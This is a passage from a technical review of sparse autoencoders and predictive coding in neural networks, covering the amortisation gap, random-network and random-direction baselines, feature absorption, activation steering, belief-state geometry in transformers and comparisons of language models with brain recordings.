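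Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$, as in the earlier example with two pixels. The latent for $(1, 0)$ has encoder weights of 1 and −1, and the latent for $(0, 1)$ has weights of −1 and 1. The combined latent, for $(0.71, 0.71)$, has two weights of 1.41 and a bias of −1.41. If both neurons have an activity of 1, the latents' totals are 0, 0 and 1.41, so only the combined latent is active. The decoder multiplies its direction by 1.41, which gives $(1, 1)$ again. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.14.

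Apart from constants and the decoder's bias, this is Olshausen and Field's cost function, and the dictionary has the same role. But sparse coding searches for the best activities for each input separately, over many steps, whereas an SAE learns one encoder and applies it to every input in a single pass. Statisticians call the SAE's approach amortised inference, because the computation used to learn the encoder is spread over all the inputs it later processes.

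The penalty also makes latents too weak. In the earlier example with one unit, an input of 2 produced an activity of only 1.5. Shi and colleagues describe a remedy, the gated SAE, that decides whether a latent is active separately from how active it is. At many of the places where its inventors tested it, it needed about half as many active latents for the same accuracy. Other designs change the rule for which latents may be active, and each rule suits some kinds of features better than others:

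| Design | Which latents are active | What suits it |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | Those with a positive total | Inputs with little total activity |
| TopK | The $k$ highest for each input | The same number of features in every input |
| BatchTopK | The highest in a batch of inputs, $k$ per input on average | A known average number of features |
| JumpReLU | Those above a learned threshold, one per latent | Features that a single threshold can detect |
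| Matryoshka | As in BatchTopK, but the first parts of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activity alone | A hierarchy of general and specific features |

### What a single pass misses

The encoder in the example also gives the right answer for $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, but it fails for $(2, 0)$. The latent for $(1, 0)$ correctly has an activity of 2, but the combined latent is also active, at 1.41, so the reconstruction is $(3, 1)$. Sparse inference would activate only the latent for $(1, 0)$.

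No other weights and bias solve the problem for activity of every strength. If the combined latent must stay inactive when only one of the two neurons is active, however strongly, then its weight on neither neuron can be positive. But then it can't respond more strongly when both neurons become more active together.

The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's answer and the best sparse answer. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proved that a one-pass encoder of this kind must have this gap when two or more features can be active at once, even where compressed sensing guarantees that the features can be recovered. The gap arises because the latents' totals are a linear function of the layer's activity, so they vary in no more dimensions than the layer has, while the true feature values vary in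 more.

They then measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions. When every method had to learn both the dictionary and the feature values, sparse coding recovered the true values more than 10 per cent better than the SAE did, and the dictionary about 10 per cent better.

On GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the comparison was less clear. O'Neill and colleagues trained 16,896 latents on a layer with 768 dimensions and had a newer language model describe 500 latents from each method. They scored how well each description predicted when its latent would be active. The median score was about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding, but 0.83 for an SAE with an extra hidden layer in its encoder. They warn that their sparse coding was probably poorly optimised, so this wasn't a fair test of full inference. The larger encoder's high score is evidence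 against the worry that more powerful encoders find features people can't understand.

Another argument for simple encoders is that the network's next layer may be unable to use a feature that only a long search can recover. Shi and colleagues say that its proponents did not test it. O'Neill and colleagues consider simple encoders too restrictive, because a layer's activity results from many rounds of computation. Better inference is therefore a better way to find out whether a sparse description exists, though simple encoders may more accurately show which features the network uses.

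Later work treats the gap as a matter of degree. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as solving the sparse coding problem approximately, and exactly only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough. Changing the encoder can also make concepts easier to detect without improving reconstruction. When *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) replaced the encoder's usual dot product, which grows with the strength of the layer's activity, with a score based on cosine similarity, the accuracy of detecting a concept from one latent rose from 0.67 to 0.81 while reconstruction stayed the same.

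### Latents that people recognise

Researchers looked for sparse codes in language representations well before SAEs became popular. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Murphy and colleagues in which people scored 46 per cent precision on an interpretability test with an ordinary compression of word vectors and 92 per cent with a sparse one. In 2021 a group including Olshausen applied sparse coding to the activity of a transformer.

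SAEs became the standard method after two studies of small transformers in 2023. One was *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic ran the other, which found latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology. In 2024 another Anthropic team, led by Adly Templeton, applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. Studies from this period found latents that responded to the same concept in several languages, or in both text and images, and some related to deception or dangerous content.

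These findings were impressive because nobody had specified the concepts in advance. A large SAE has too many latents for people to inspect, so researchers have a language model describe a latent from the inputs that activate it most, then test whether the description predicts which other inputs activate it. A high score shows that the description fits the latent, but not that the network learned the feature, or even that the network's activity combines several features. In one study of image networks that O'Neill and colleagues mention, k-means clustering scored higher than SAEs, even though it assigns each input to a single cluster.

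### Do random networks have interpretable latents too?

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the control that the earlier experiments on sparsity also needed. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. One random version kept the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. Another also kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. A third was the model before training. For comparison, they fed the trained model a new random vector in place of a token's embedding each time the token occurred, which removed all consistent information about the text.

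In the larger models, the descriptions of latents scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. With the inconsistent vectors, the descriptions scored close to chance. In the smallest models, they scored lower for random networks than for trained ones, and the Anthropic team had found a clear difference between random and trained one-layer transformers.

An SAE can find interpretable latents in a random network because the network still receives real text. If the network turns the word "Tuesday" into the same random pattern every time, a latent that responds to this pattern is easy to describe, although the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays. Random weights can also preserve a sparse description that is already in the input. If the input is a sparse combination $D\mathbf{z}$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $(WD)\mathbf{z}$, which has the same sparse values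 and new directions. Nonlinear layers may also add sparse structure. In Heap and colleagues' toy experiments, a random network turned dense random inputs into activity that an SAE could describe sparsely.

Training did change the latents in a way that the scores did not measure. In trained networks, the latents of later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if these layers represent more abstract properties, while in random networks latents at every layer usually responded to only one or a few specific tokens. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess models in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that language is different because its concepts already occur sparsely in the text, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

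So a layer's sparse description and its interpretable latents may come from the text and the architecture. To attribute them to training, researchers have to measure something that random networks lack, such as abstractness. Heap and colleagues call their own measure of abstractness preliminary.

### Can SAEs find features that are known?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activity from 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and sparsity, then checked how closely the latents' directions matched those of the features.

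When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activity but recovered almost no features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs now explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. An SAE can miss so many features and still reconstruct so well partly because the rare ones are seldom active, so getting them wrong reduces accuracy only slightly. With the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all the times a feature is active.

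This was a hard test because 100 dimensions left no margin. In the formula from compressed sensing, $K\log(N/K)$ is about 101 for 20 active features out of 3,200, even if the constant is only 1. But TopK succeeded when the features had equal frequencies, so an SAE could learn the directions. The other three designs explained most of the variance in the same data without finding those directions, so good reconstruction does not establish that an SAE has found the right features.

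### Random directions as a baseline

The true features of a real network are unknown, a problem that *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also raises. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones, all trained on the same activity from real language models. Their control kept the trained network and restricted what the SAE could learn, whereas Heap and colleagues randomised the network and trained the SAE in full.

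In the frozen-decoder baseline, the latents' directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to use them. In the frozen-encoder baseline, fixed random weights determine what each latent responds to, and the SAE learns only thresholds and directions. In the soft-frozen-decoder baseline, the directions start out random and can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

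The table shows results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active. The probing score is the accuracy of detecting a concept, such as positive sentiment, from the single best latent. Guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing copies selected latents from one token to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". After a good edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

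| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The best baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that the usual tests can't establish whether features are meaningful. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs themselves.

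The claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong, for two reasons. First, no single baseline equals the trained SAE on every measure. The best baseline score in probing (0.69) comes from the frozen decoder, and the best in causal editing (0.73) comes from the soft-frozen one. Second, across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

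The soft-frozen decoder can also learn much more than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature of the network, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. That is far above chance, since two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 to any given feature, but this doesn't rule out a similarity of 0.6.

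Raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which still allows an overlap of about 0.31 with a learned direction, lowered the causal editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score only from 0.66 to 0.64. These scores therefore change little even when the directions change a lot, which supports the criticism of the tests. The frozen decoder is the better control for whether learned directions matter, and in this layer they clearly matter for reconstruction and causal editing.

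The criticism is most convincing for probing. Even with random directions, the encoder learns from a trained network's activity, which contains a lot of information about the text. With more than 70,000 latents, one is likely to correlate with sentiment. The higher probing accuracy in *Size Doesn't Matter* shows that better encoders can still raise this score, but telling whether they also find truer features would require a comparison with random directions.

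The reconstruction results are the best evidence here that the activity can be described sparsely. With the same number of active latents, learned directions explain 85 per cent of the variance and random directions explain 57 per cent, so the activity has some structure that particular directions capture better than others.

### Is there only one sparse description?

If a layer's activity had a single best sparse description and SAEs found it, they would learn the same features whatever their random starting weights. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in 2025 by training SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 per cent of their features.

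The other 70 per cent may still be real features. Suppose the network had 440,000 features that were equally easy to find, and each run found 131,000 of them at random. Two runs would then also share about 30 per cent of their latents, though every latent would be real. But even if they are all real, any one SAE finds only a sample of the network's features, so a missing latent doesn't show that the network lacks that feature.

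The latents an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAEs had missed something. Others were versions of latents the smaller SAEs already had. The researchers also trained an SAE on the directions of another SAE's latents, and it split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger SAEs may therefore find more features but also combine simpler ones, so there is no obvious size at which the latents are the network's basic units.

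A related problem is feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. They looked for latents that detect a word's first letter. A latent might respond to most words that start with S but not to "short", because a latent specific to "short" has absorbed the information about the letter.

The penalty on activity favours this. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions at right angles, each with a value of 1 when present. Reconstructing the word "short" with a separate latent for each direction takes a total activity of 2, while a single latent pointing halfway between them needs only 1.41. Because "short" always starts with S, the single latent reconstructs it equally well with a lower penalty. The single latent would also have a lower penalty in sparse coding with perfect inference, so closing the amortisation gap would not solve the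 problem.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption because the first part of the dictionary has to reconstruct the activity without the specific latents that come later. Shi and colleagues report that absorption of first letters in Gemma 2 2B fell from 0.49 to 0.05, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. The improvement depends on assuming that features form a hierarchy. In tests on board games, where researchers knew the correct features, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs.

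Sai Sumedh Hindupur and colleagues argued in 2025 that each SAE design assumes something about how features are arranged and can miss features arranged differently. One design may miss a feature that another detects, such as a feature that occupies several dimensions or that no single threshold can separate from the rest. The artificial data showed that when two designs disagree, the one with the lower reconstruction error is not necessarily right.

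The evidence is therefore against a unique description, at least for the SAEs that researchers train in practice. One might still exist under the right assumptions. For example, TopK recovered the features almost perfectly when they were equally common. But it did not repeat that success on real activity, where partly random versions of TopK were again competitive with the trained one.

### Does the network compute with the latents?

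To find out whether a direction matters to the network, researchers have to change the activity and watch what happens. The usual method, called steering, adds a multiple of a latent's direction to a layer while the network is running:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction and $\alpha$ the strength. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had strengthened a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and sometimes answered as if it were the bridge.

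Steering has since produced more useful changes. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, strengthened one latent associated with reasoning, and the model began to solve mathematical problems step by step. Steering at a constant strength often made the model repeat single words, so Xie reduced the strength with each token. With this change, SAEs did better on mathematical benchmarks than a simpler method, which steers along the difference between the average activity for two sets of examples. The two methods did equally well on a test of following instructions.

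SAE steering has had mixed results in practice. In *AxBench*, a 2025 comparison on two Gemma models, prompting changed the output more effectively than every other method, and simple baselines outperformed SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that SAEs can perform about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, if researchers select and label the latents properly. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, which tried to repeat the bridge experiment with an open model, also got better results from SAE steering than *AxBench* would suggest, but still found prompting more effective.

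Whether prompting works better has little bearing on how the network computes. Xie's experiment is more relevant because a latent's label correctly predicted the effect of changing the latent, which is evidence that later layers respond to its direction in a meaningful way. It doesn't show that the direction belongs to a sparse code, since steering with the difference between two averages also works and involves no sparsity. Steering can also push the activity far outside its normal range, where the network's response may reveal little about what it ordinarily does.

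Tests on a known task come closer to the network's ordinary computation. Shi and colleagues review work by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues on how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to". Earlier research had identified the properties that the model uses, such as which name appears twice, and Makelov and colleagues built a reference dictionary from them. They tested this dictionary and SAEs on whether each preserved the model's behaviour, whether removing its contents destroyed the behaviour, and whether editing two latents had the same effect as changing the sentence. SAEs trained on sentences from the task came close to the reference. SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test, though Makelov and colleagues had spent less effort on tuning them.

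An SAE can also devote many latents to activity that the network hardly uses, because reconstruction error gives the most weight to the directions in which activity varies most, whether or not they affect the output. Dan Braun and colleagues compared an ordinary SAE with one that also had to preserve the model's output and its later activity. The ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction, while the other had two. Replacing the activity along that direction with values from other inputs, except at the first token, barely changed the output. Hundreds of latents could therefore contribute to a good sparse description of the layer but reveal almost nothing about its computation.

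The interventions support the claim that networks compute with some of the directions SAEs find, but researchers have tested only a small selection of latents, often chosen because they seemed likely to work. A stronger test would choose latents at random, use each one's label to predict the effect of removing it, and compare the results with those for random directions of equal variance.

Even success on that test would not show that the network is a sparse coder in Olshausen and Field's sense. The SAE imposes sparsity when it describes the activity, and if researchers use full sparse coding instead, the competition between explanations takes place in their algorithm. To show that the network does something similar, they would have to find competition in its own layers, for example with the silencing test described earlier.

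## What do networks learn when they are trained to predict?

A network trained to predict is not necessarily a predictive coder. The training loss compares the network's prediction with what came next, but this comparison happens outside the network. After training, the network can predict without any units that subtract a prediction from an input.

*Local learning is all you need* (Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig, 2026) lists six requirements for predictive coding, including separate groups of units for predictions and errors. Standard language models are not designed with such groups, and their layers only pass signals forward within one step. Error units could still develop during training, but accurate prediction is not evidence that they have.

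Training a network to predict is closer to the second idea called predictive coding, in which a code keeps whatever helps to predict the future. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* contrasts this aim with efficient coding, sparse coding and predictive coding in its other sense, which all aim to represent all of the current input.

### Filters that favour the recent past

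In *Sensory cortex is optimized for prediction of future input*, Singer, Teramoto and colleagues (2018) trained small networks on natural videos and sounds. The video network received seven frames of a patch of film, covering 280 milliseconds, and had to predict the pixels of the next frame. The sound network received 200 milliseconds of sound, split into frequency bands roughly as the ear does, and had to predict the following 15 milliseconds. Each network had one hidden layer. The loss penalised large weights but not the units' activity.

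Many of the units trained on video developed striped, oriented filters. Many learning rules produce such filters, so their timing is more informative than their shape. Neurons in the visual and auditory cortex respond most to very recent input. In the auditory cortex, a typical receptive field has brief excitation close to the present and longer inhibition further back. The trained networks developed this asymmetry too. When Singer and colleagues trained a sparse coding model on the same data, it matched the spatial shape of visual receptive fields well, but its patterns were either symmetrical in time or stretched across the whole period.

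A simple case shows why prediction favours recent input. Suppose the brightness at each moment is 0.8 times the previous brightness plus a random change. The best prediction is then 0.8 times the latest value, and the earlier values add nothing. Training a model to reconstruct all seven moments does not favour the latest one in this way.

The researchers also varied the number of hidden units and the strength of the weight penalty. Across 55 combinations, the networks trained on sound that predicted better also had receptive fields more like those of 114 neurons recorded in ferrets ($r^2 = 0.8$). In the sparse coding model, better reconstruction was not associated with a closer match. This gives the prediction account an advantage, because its settings can be chosen by how well the network predicts, without looking at the neurons.

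Sparse activity does not seem to explain the result, since the best-predicting networks were only moderately sparse compared with the others in the search. But the comparison with the sparse coding model does not isolate the effect of predicting, because that model differed from the prediction networks in architecture and penalty as well as in goal.

In *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction as a model of the mammalian dorsal visual pathway*, Klavinskis-Whiting, King and Harper (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of prediction. Their network has three groups of units, with connections forward, backward and within each group. The first group predicts the next video frame, the second predicts the first group's next activity, and the third predicts the second's. For comparison, they trained a hierarchical recurrent autoencoder, which reproduces its input instead of predicting it.

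One test used two striped patterns drifting across each other in different directions, which people see as a single plaid moving in one direction. Most neurons in V1 respond to the motion of the separate stripes, while some in a higher area respond to the motion of the plaid. In the prediction network, responses to the plaid became stronger from one group to the next, as they do in macaques. In the autoencoder they hardly changed, which suggests that the prediction objective contributed to the increase.

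The results were different for surround suppression, in which a neuron responds less when a stimulus extends beyond its receptive field. One example is endstopping, which Rao and Ballard explained with error units. In the prediction network, the first group's response to the largest stimuli was 24.8 per cent lower with feedback than without, although training did not involve passing errors between groups. On an index of suppression, the network averaged 55, compared with 37 for mouse V1. The autoencoder averaged 85, and a prediction network without recurrent connections averaged only 7. In these models, suppression depended more on recurrence than on prediction and did not require a design with error units.

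### Predicting representations instead of pixels

In a film of a tree in the wind, the trunk is easy to predict, but the exact position of each leaf is not. A network trained to predict pixels with the smallest squared error minimizes this error by predicting a blurred average for the leaves. The error on the leaves stays in the loss however well the network predicts the rest of the image. Two families of methods avoid this problem by predicting a representation of the future input instead of the input itself.

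In 2018 Aäron van den Oord, Yazhe Li and Oriol Vinyals introduced contrastive predictive coding. One part of the network turns each piece of input into a representation $\mathbf{z}$, and another summarises the past as $\mathbf{c}$. The network then has to pick out the true future from a set of candidates, most of which come from other places or recordings. If $s(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{z})$ is the score it gives a candidate and $\mathbf{z}^+$ is the true one, the loss is

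$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{z}^+)}}{\sum_j e^{s(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{z}_j)}}$$

If four candidates have equal scores, the true one gets a probability of 0.25 and the loss is 1.39. If the true one scores 3 and the others 0, its probability rises to 0.87 and the loss falls to 0.14. Random movements of leaves can't be predicted from the past, so they don't help the network choose, and the loss gives it no reason to represent them. Despite its name, the method needs no units that subtract predictions from inputs. Gütlin and colleagues describe its loss as pulling valid predictions and future inputs together and pushing invalid ones apart.

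In the first experiments on speech, van den Oord's team applied a simple linear classifier to the representation a predictive network had learned, and identified the speaker with 97.4 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 64.6 per cent. An untrained network reached 1.9 and 27.6 per cent, and a network trained with labels reached 98.5 and 74.6. The predictive network came closer to the one trained with labels at identifying speakers, who stay the same throughout a recording, than at identifying sounds, which change from moment to moment.

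V-JEPA, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, predicts representations without comparing candidates. It hides large parts of a video, encodes the rest and predicts the representation of the hidden parts. The network could easily make every prediction correct by giving every video the same representation. To prevent this, V-JEPA takes its targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which gradient descent does not change directly.

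In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues measured V-JEPA's prediction error on pairs of videos, one possible and one physically impossible, in which, for example, an object vanished behind a screen. On one benchmark, the error was larger for the impossible video in 98 per cent of pairs. A network that predicted pixels and several large multimodal language models performed close to chance. V-JEPA's predictions therefore reflect some regularities in how objects behave. The researchers calculated the errors themselves, from the network's predictions and its representations of what came next, so the result is not evidence that V-JEPA contains error units.

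A larger version, V-JEPA 2, learned from more than a million hours of video. In 2025 Mido Assran and colleagues then trained a predictor on under 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how an arm's movements would change the representation. The system compared predicted outcomes with a picture of the goal, and could in this way make robot arms pick up and put down objects in laboratories where the team had collected no training data. Its representations must therefore contain much of the information that matters for action.

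Predictable features are not always useful, though. Vlad Sobal and colleagues found in 2022 that networks of this general kind coped well with distracting noise that changed in every frame, but failed when the noise stayed fixed. A fixed pattern is perfectly predictable, so a network can reduce its loss by representing the pattern and ignoring the moving object.

### Straighter paths through representation space

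Prediction is easier if a representation changes steadily over time, because the next step can then repeat the last one. Let $\mathbf{z}_t$ be the representation at time $t$ and $\mathbf{v}_t = \mathbf{z}_{t+1}-\mathbf{z}_t$ the change to the next moment. The curvature is the angle between successive changes:

$$\theta_t = \arccos\left(\frac{\mathbf{v}_{t-1}\cdot\mathbf{v}_t}{\|\mathbf{v}_{t-1}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}_t\|}\right)$$

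Suppose a bright dot moves across three pixels, giving the images $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The changes are $(-1,1,0)$ and $(0,-1,1)$, and the curvature, which is the angle between them, is 120 degrees. Repeating the last change would produce $(0,-1,2)$, which is not an image of a dot. If the network represents the dot's position as 1, 2 and 3, the curvature is zero and repeating the last change correctly gives 4.

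Olivier Hénaff, Robbe Goris and Eero Simoncelli proposed in 2019 that human vision straightens natural videos in this way. They asked people to tell apart frames from short sequences and used the pattern of errors to estimate the path the frames take in perception. Natural videos followed straighter paths in perception than in pixels. Artificial sequences in which one frame faded evenly into another followed perfectly straight paths in pixels but more curved ones in perception, which rules out a visual system that simply smooths everything.

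Straightening appears in some networks trained on prediction. Eghbal Hosseini and Evelina Fedorenko reported in 2023 that the path of a sentence through a language model became straighter from the early to the middle layers, and more so in models that predicted the next word better. Other kinds of training can also produce straightening. Anne Harrington and colleagues found in the same year that many networks trained on still images do not straighten natural videos, but that training them to resist adversarial examples made their representations straighter.

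In 2024, Xueyan Niu, Cristina Savin and Eero Simoncelli made straightness the training objective. They used artificial image sequences that changed smoothly, and added terms to the loss to stop the network from giving every image the same representation. The network learned to separate an object's identity from properties such as its position, and it resisted noise and adversarial attacks better than networks trained to ignore random distortions. This shows that straight representations are useful, but not how often ordinary training produces them, because the loss rewarded straightness directly.

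### Why does prediction require beliefs about hidden states?

Some data come from a source whose state is not part of the network's input. An example is a hidden Markov model with two states, A and B, that outputs a 1 or a 0 at each step. It outputs a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B, and then stays in its state with probability 0.9.

An observer who starts with even odds and sees a 1 should raise the probability of state A to

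$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.3} \approx 0.73$$

The machine may then switch, so the probability of A at the next step is $0.73\times0.9+0.27\times0.1$, or about 0.68. The probability that the next symbol is also a 1 is therefore about 0.64. The best prediction depends on the order of the symbols as well as the number of ones. After a 1 and then a 0, the probability of state A at the next step is 0.40, but after a 0 and then a 1 it is 0.51.

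Researchers call this distribution over hidden states a belief state, without implying that the system has beliefs in the ordinary sense. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state more generally as any summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. For a process with any number of states, let the row vector $\eta$ hold their probabilities, and let entry $ij$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ be the probability of printing $x$ and moving from state $i$ to state $j$. Seeing $x$ changes the belief to

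$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a theory of what an ideal predictor has to keep track of. A real network might get by with less, for instance by remembering only the last few symbols.

### Finding belief states in transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on symbols from such processes. They then fitted a linear probe, a regression from the network's activity to the correct belief. One process, called Mess3, has three hidden states, and its possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. The probe found a two-dimensional projection of the 64-dimensional activity that closely reproduced this fractal. The fractal sharpened during training and disappeared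 when the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

In Mess3, however, each belief implies a different prediction for the next symbol. The same is true of the two-state machine, where the probability of a 1 is $0.3 + 0.5b$ if $b$ is the probability of state A. Anyone who knows the prediction can work out the belief, so finding the belief in a network does not show that the network represents more than its prediction for the next symbol.

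A second process makes it possible to distinguish beliefs from next-bit predictions. It repeatedly generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who does not know where a group of three begins can hold 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same odds for the next bit. In the trained network, the distances between representations matched the distances between beliefs closely ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match) and those between next-bit predictions much less closely (0.31). The network therefore kept distinctions that would matter only for later bits, although it was trained to predict one bit at a time. No single layer represented the beliefs well, so the probe had to combine activity from all the layers to find them.

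The theory specified this shape in advance, so the result is a striking success for it. Still, the theory does not require that a linear probe can read the beliefs. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. They also had not tested whether the network updates its beliefs using anything like the formula above. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) offers one account of how it might do so, in which attention moves information within the space of beliefs.

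A more basic worry is that the probe may be computing the beliefs itself. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) trained 15 transformers until their predictions were nearly optimal. Linear probes then recovered the beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.93 on easy processes and 0.78 on hard ones. But probes on the trained networks did not reliably outperform probes on untrained ones, and a baseline that used only the last four symbols did as well or better. As with sparse autoencoders on random networks, the structure can come from the input, because in many processes the last few symbols largely determine the belief. A shuffled control cannot detect this problem, because shuffling destroys the link between inputs and beliefs for any network, trained or not.

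### More complex processes and larger models

If several hidden processes run at once, a network could represent a joint belief about all of them or a separate belief about each. The joint belief needs far more dimensions. For two independent processes with three states each, a joint belief assigns probabilities to nine combined states and needs eight dimensions, while separate beliefs need two dimensions per process, or four in total.

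In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes into a single stream with a vocabulary of 432 symbols, without marking which parts came from which process. Representing the processes jointly would take 242 dimensions, while representing them separately would take 10. During training, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's activations fell to about 10. Larger networks, with 480 dimensions available, gave similar results. When the processes were not truly independent, representing them separately made the predictions worse, but the networks still learned separate representations first and added dimensions later.

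This looks like an efficient code, but in the larger networks neither a shortage of dimensions nor weight decay produced it. As with uneven sensitivity in image networks, learning seems to lead to an efficient solution even when no limit forces it. In these data, however, each process's belief corresponded exactly to a prediction of its next output, so the experiment shows that networks separate the parts, but not that they represent beliefs beyond the next step.

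In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended this to simulated agents that respond to each other's outputs. To test whether the network uses the beliefs, they replaced the part of its activity that encoded one agent's state with the belief from a different sequence, and left the other agent's part unchanged. The output moved about 98 per cent of the way from the original prediction to the one implied by the new combination. Such edits did not work well for some other processes.

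The theory also made the less obvious prediction that hiding one agent's outputs would increase the number of dimensions a network uses. The network then has less to predict, but an observer can no longer keep the beliefs about the two agents separate. In one set of processes, the ideal number of dimensions rises from 8 to about 22. In the trained networks, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95 per cent of the variance rose from 16 to 27 on average. The networks used more dimensions than the ideal in both cases, but the number rose, as predicted, in all ten comparisons.

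These networks had been trained only on the artificial processes. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, that had been trained on ordinary data. They gave each model a prompt of 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. The weights did not change, so the model could learn the process only from the prompt. Its predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, probes recovered the beliefs with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99.

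The researchers' own controls show that those figures overstate the evidence. Probes could still recover the beliefs implied by the full process with surprising accuracy when the prompt contained only random letters, or letters that depended only on the one before. But letters from the full process usually gave a higher score, and the size of the difference roughly followed the theory. In two of the four families of processes, the network's activity also contained more information about beliefs than the exact next-letter probabilities did.

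Balcells and colleagues then replaced the activity for the last ten letters with the pattern for a different belief. The output shifted towards the prediction that this belief implies, and random beliefs had no such effect. Since a belief includes a prediction of the next letter, that part alone could have caused the shift. They acknowledge that it is still unresolved whether the rest of the information in the belief affects later predictions.

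Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, or whether a small set of them exists. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a way to search for belief-like shapes in a language model without knowing the states in advance. The untrained-network problem is harder in this kind of search because there is no known correct answer to compare the shapes with.

### Do language models match brains because both predict words?

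Researchers have also compared the activity of networks trained on next-word prediction with brain recordings from people reading or listening to language. They fit a regression from the model's activity to the recordings on part of the text, then test how well it predicts the recordings for the rest. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues did this for 43 language models. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the brain recordings better, but models that were better at other language tasks did not. Schrimpf's team concluded that predicting words shapes the brain's language system too. Untrained models also predicted the recordings to some extent, so part of the match came from the architecture.

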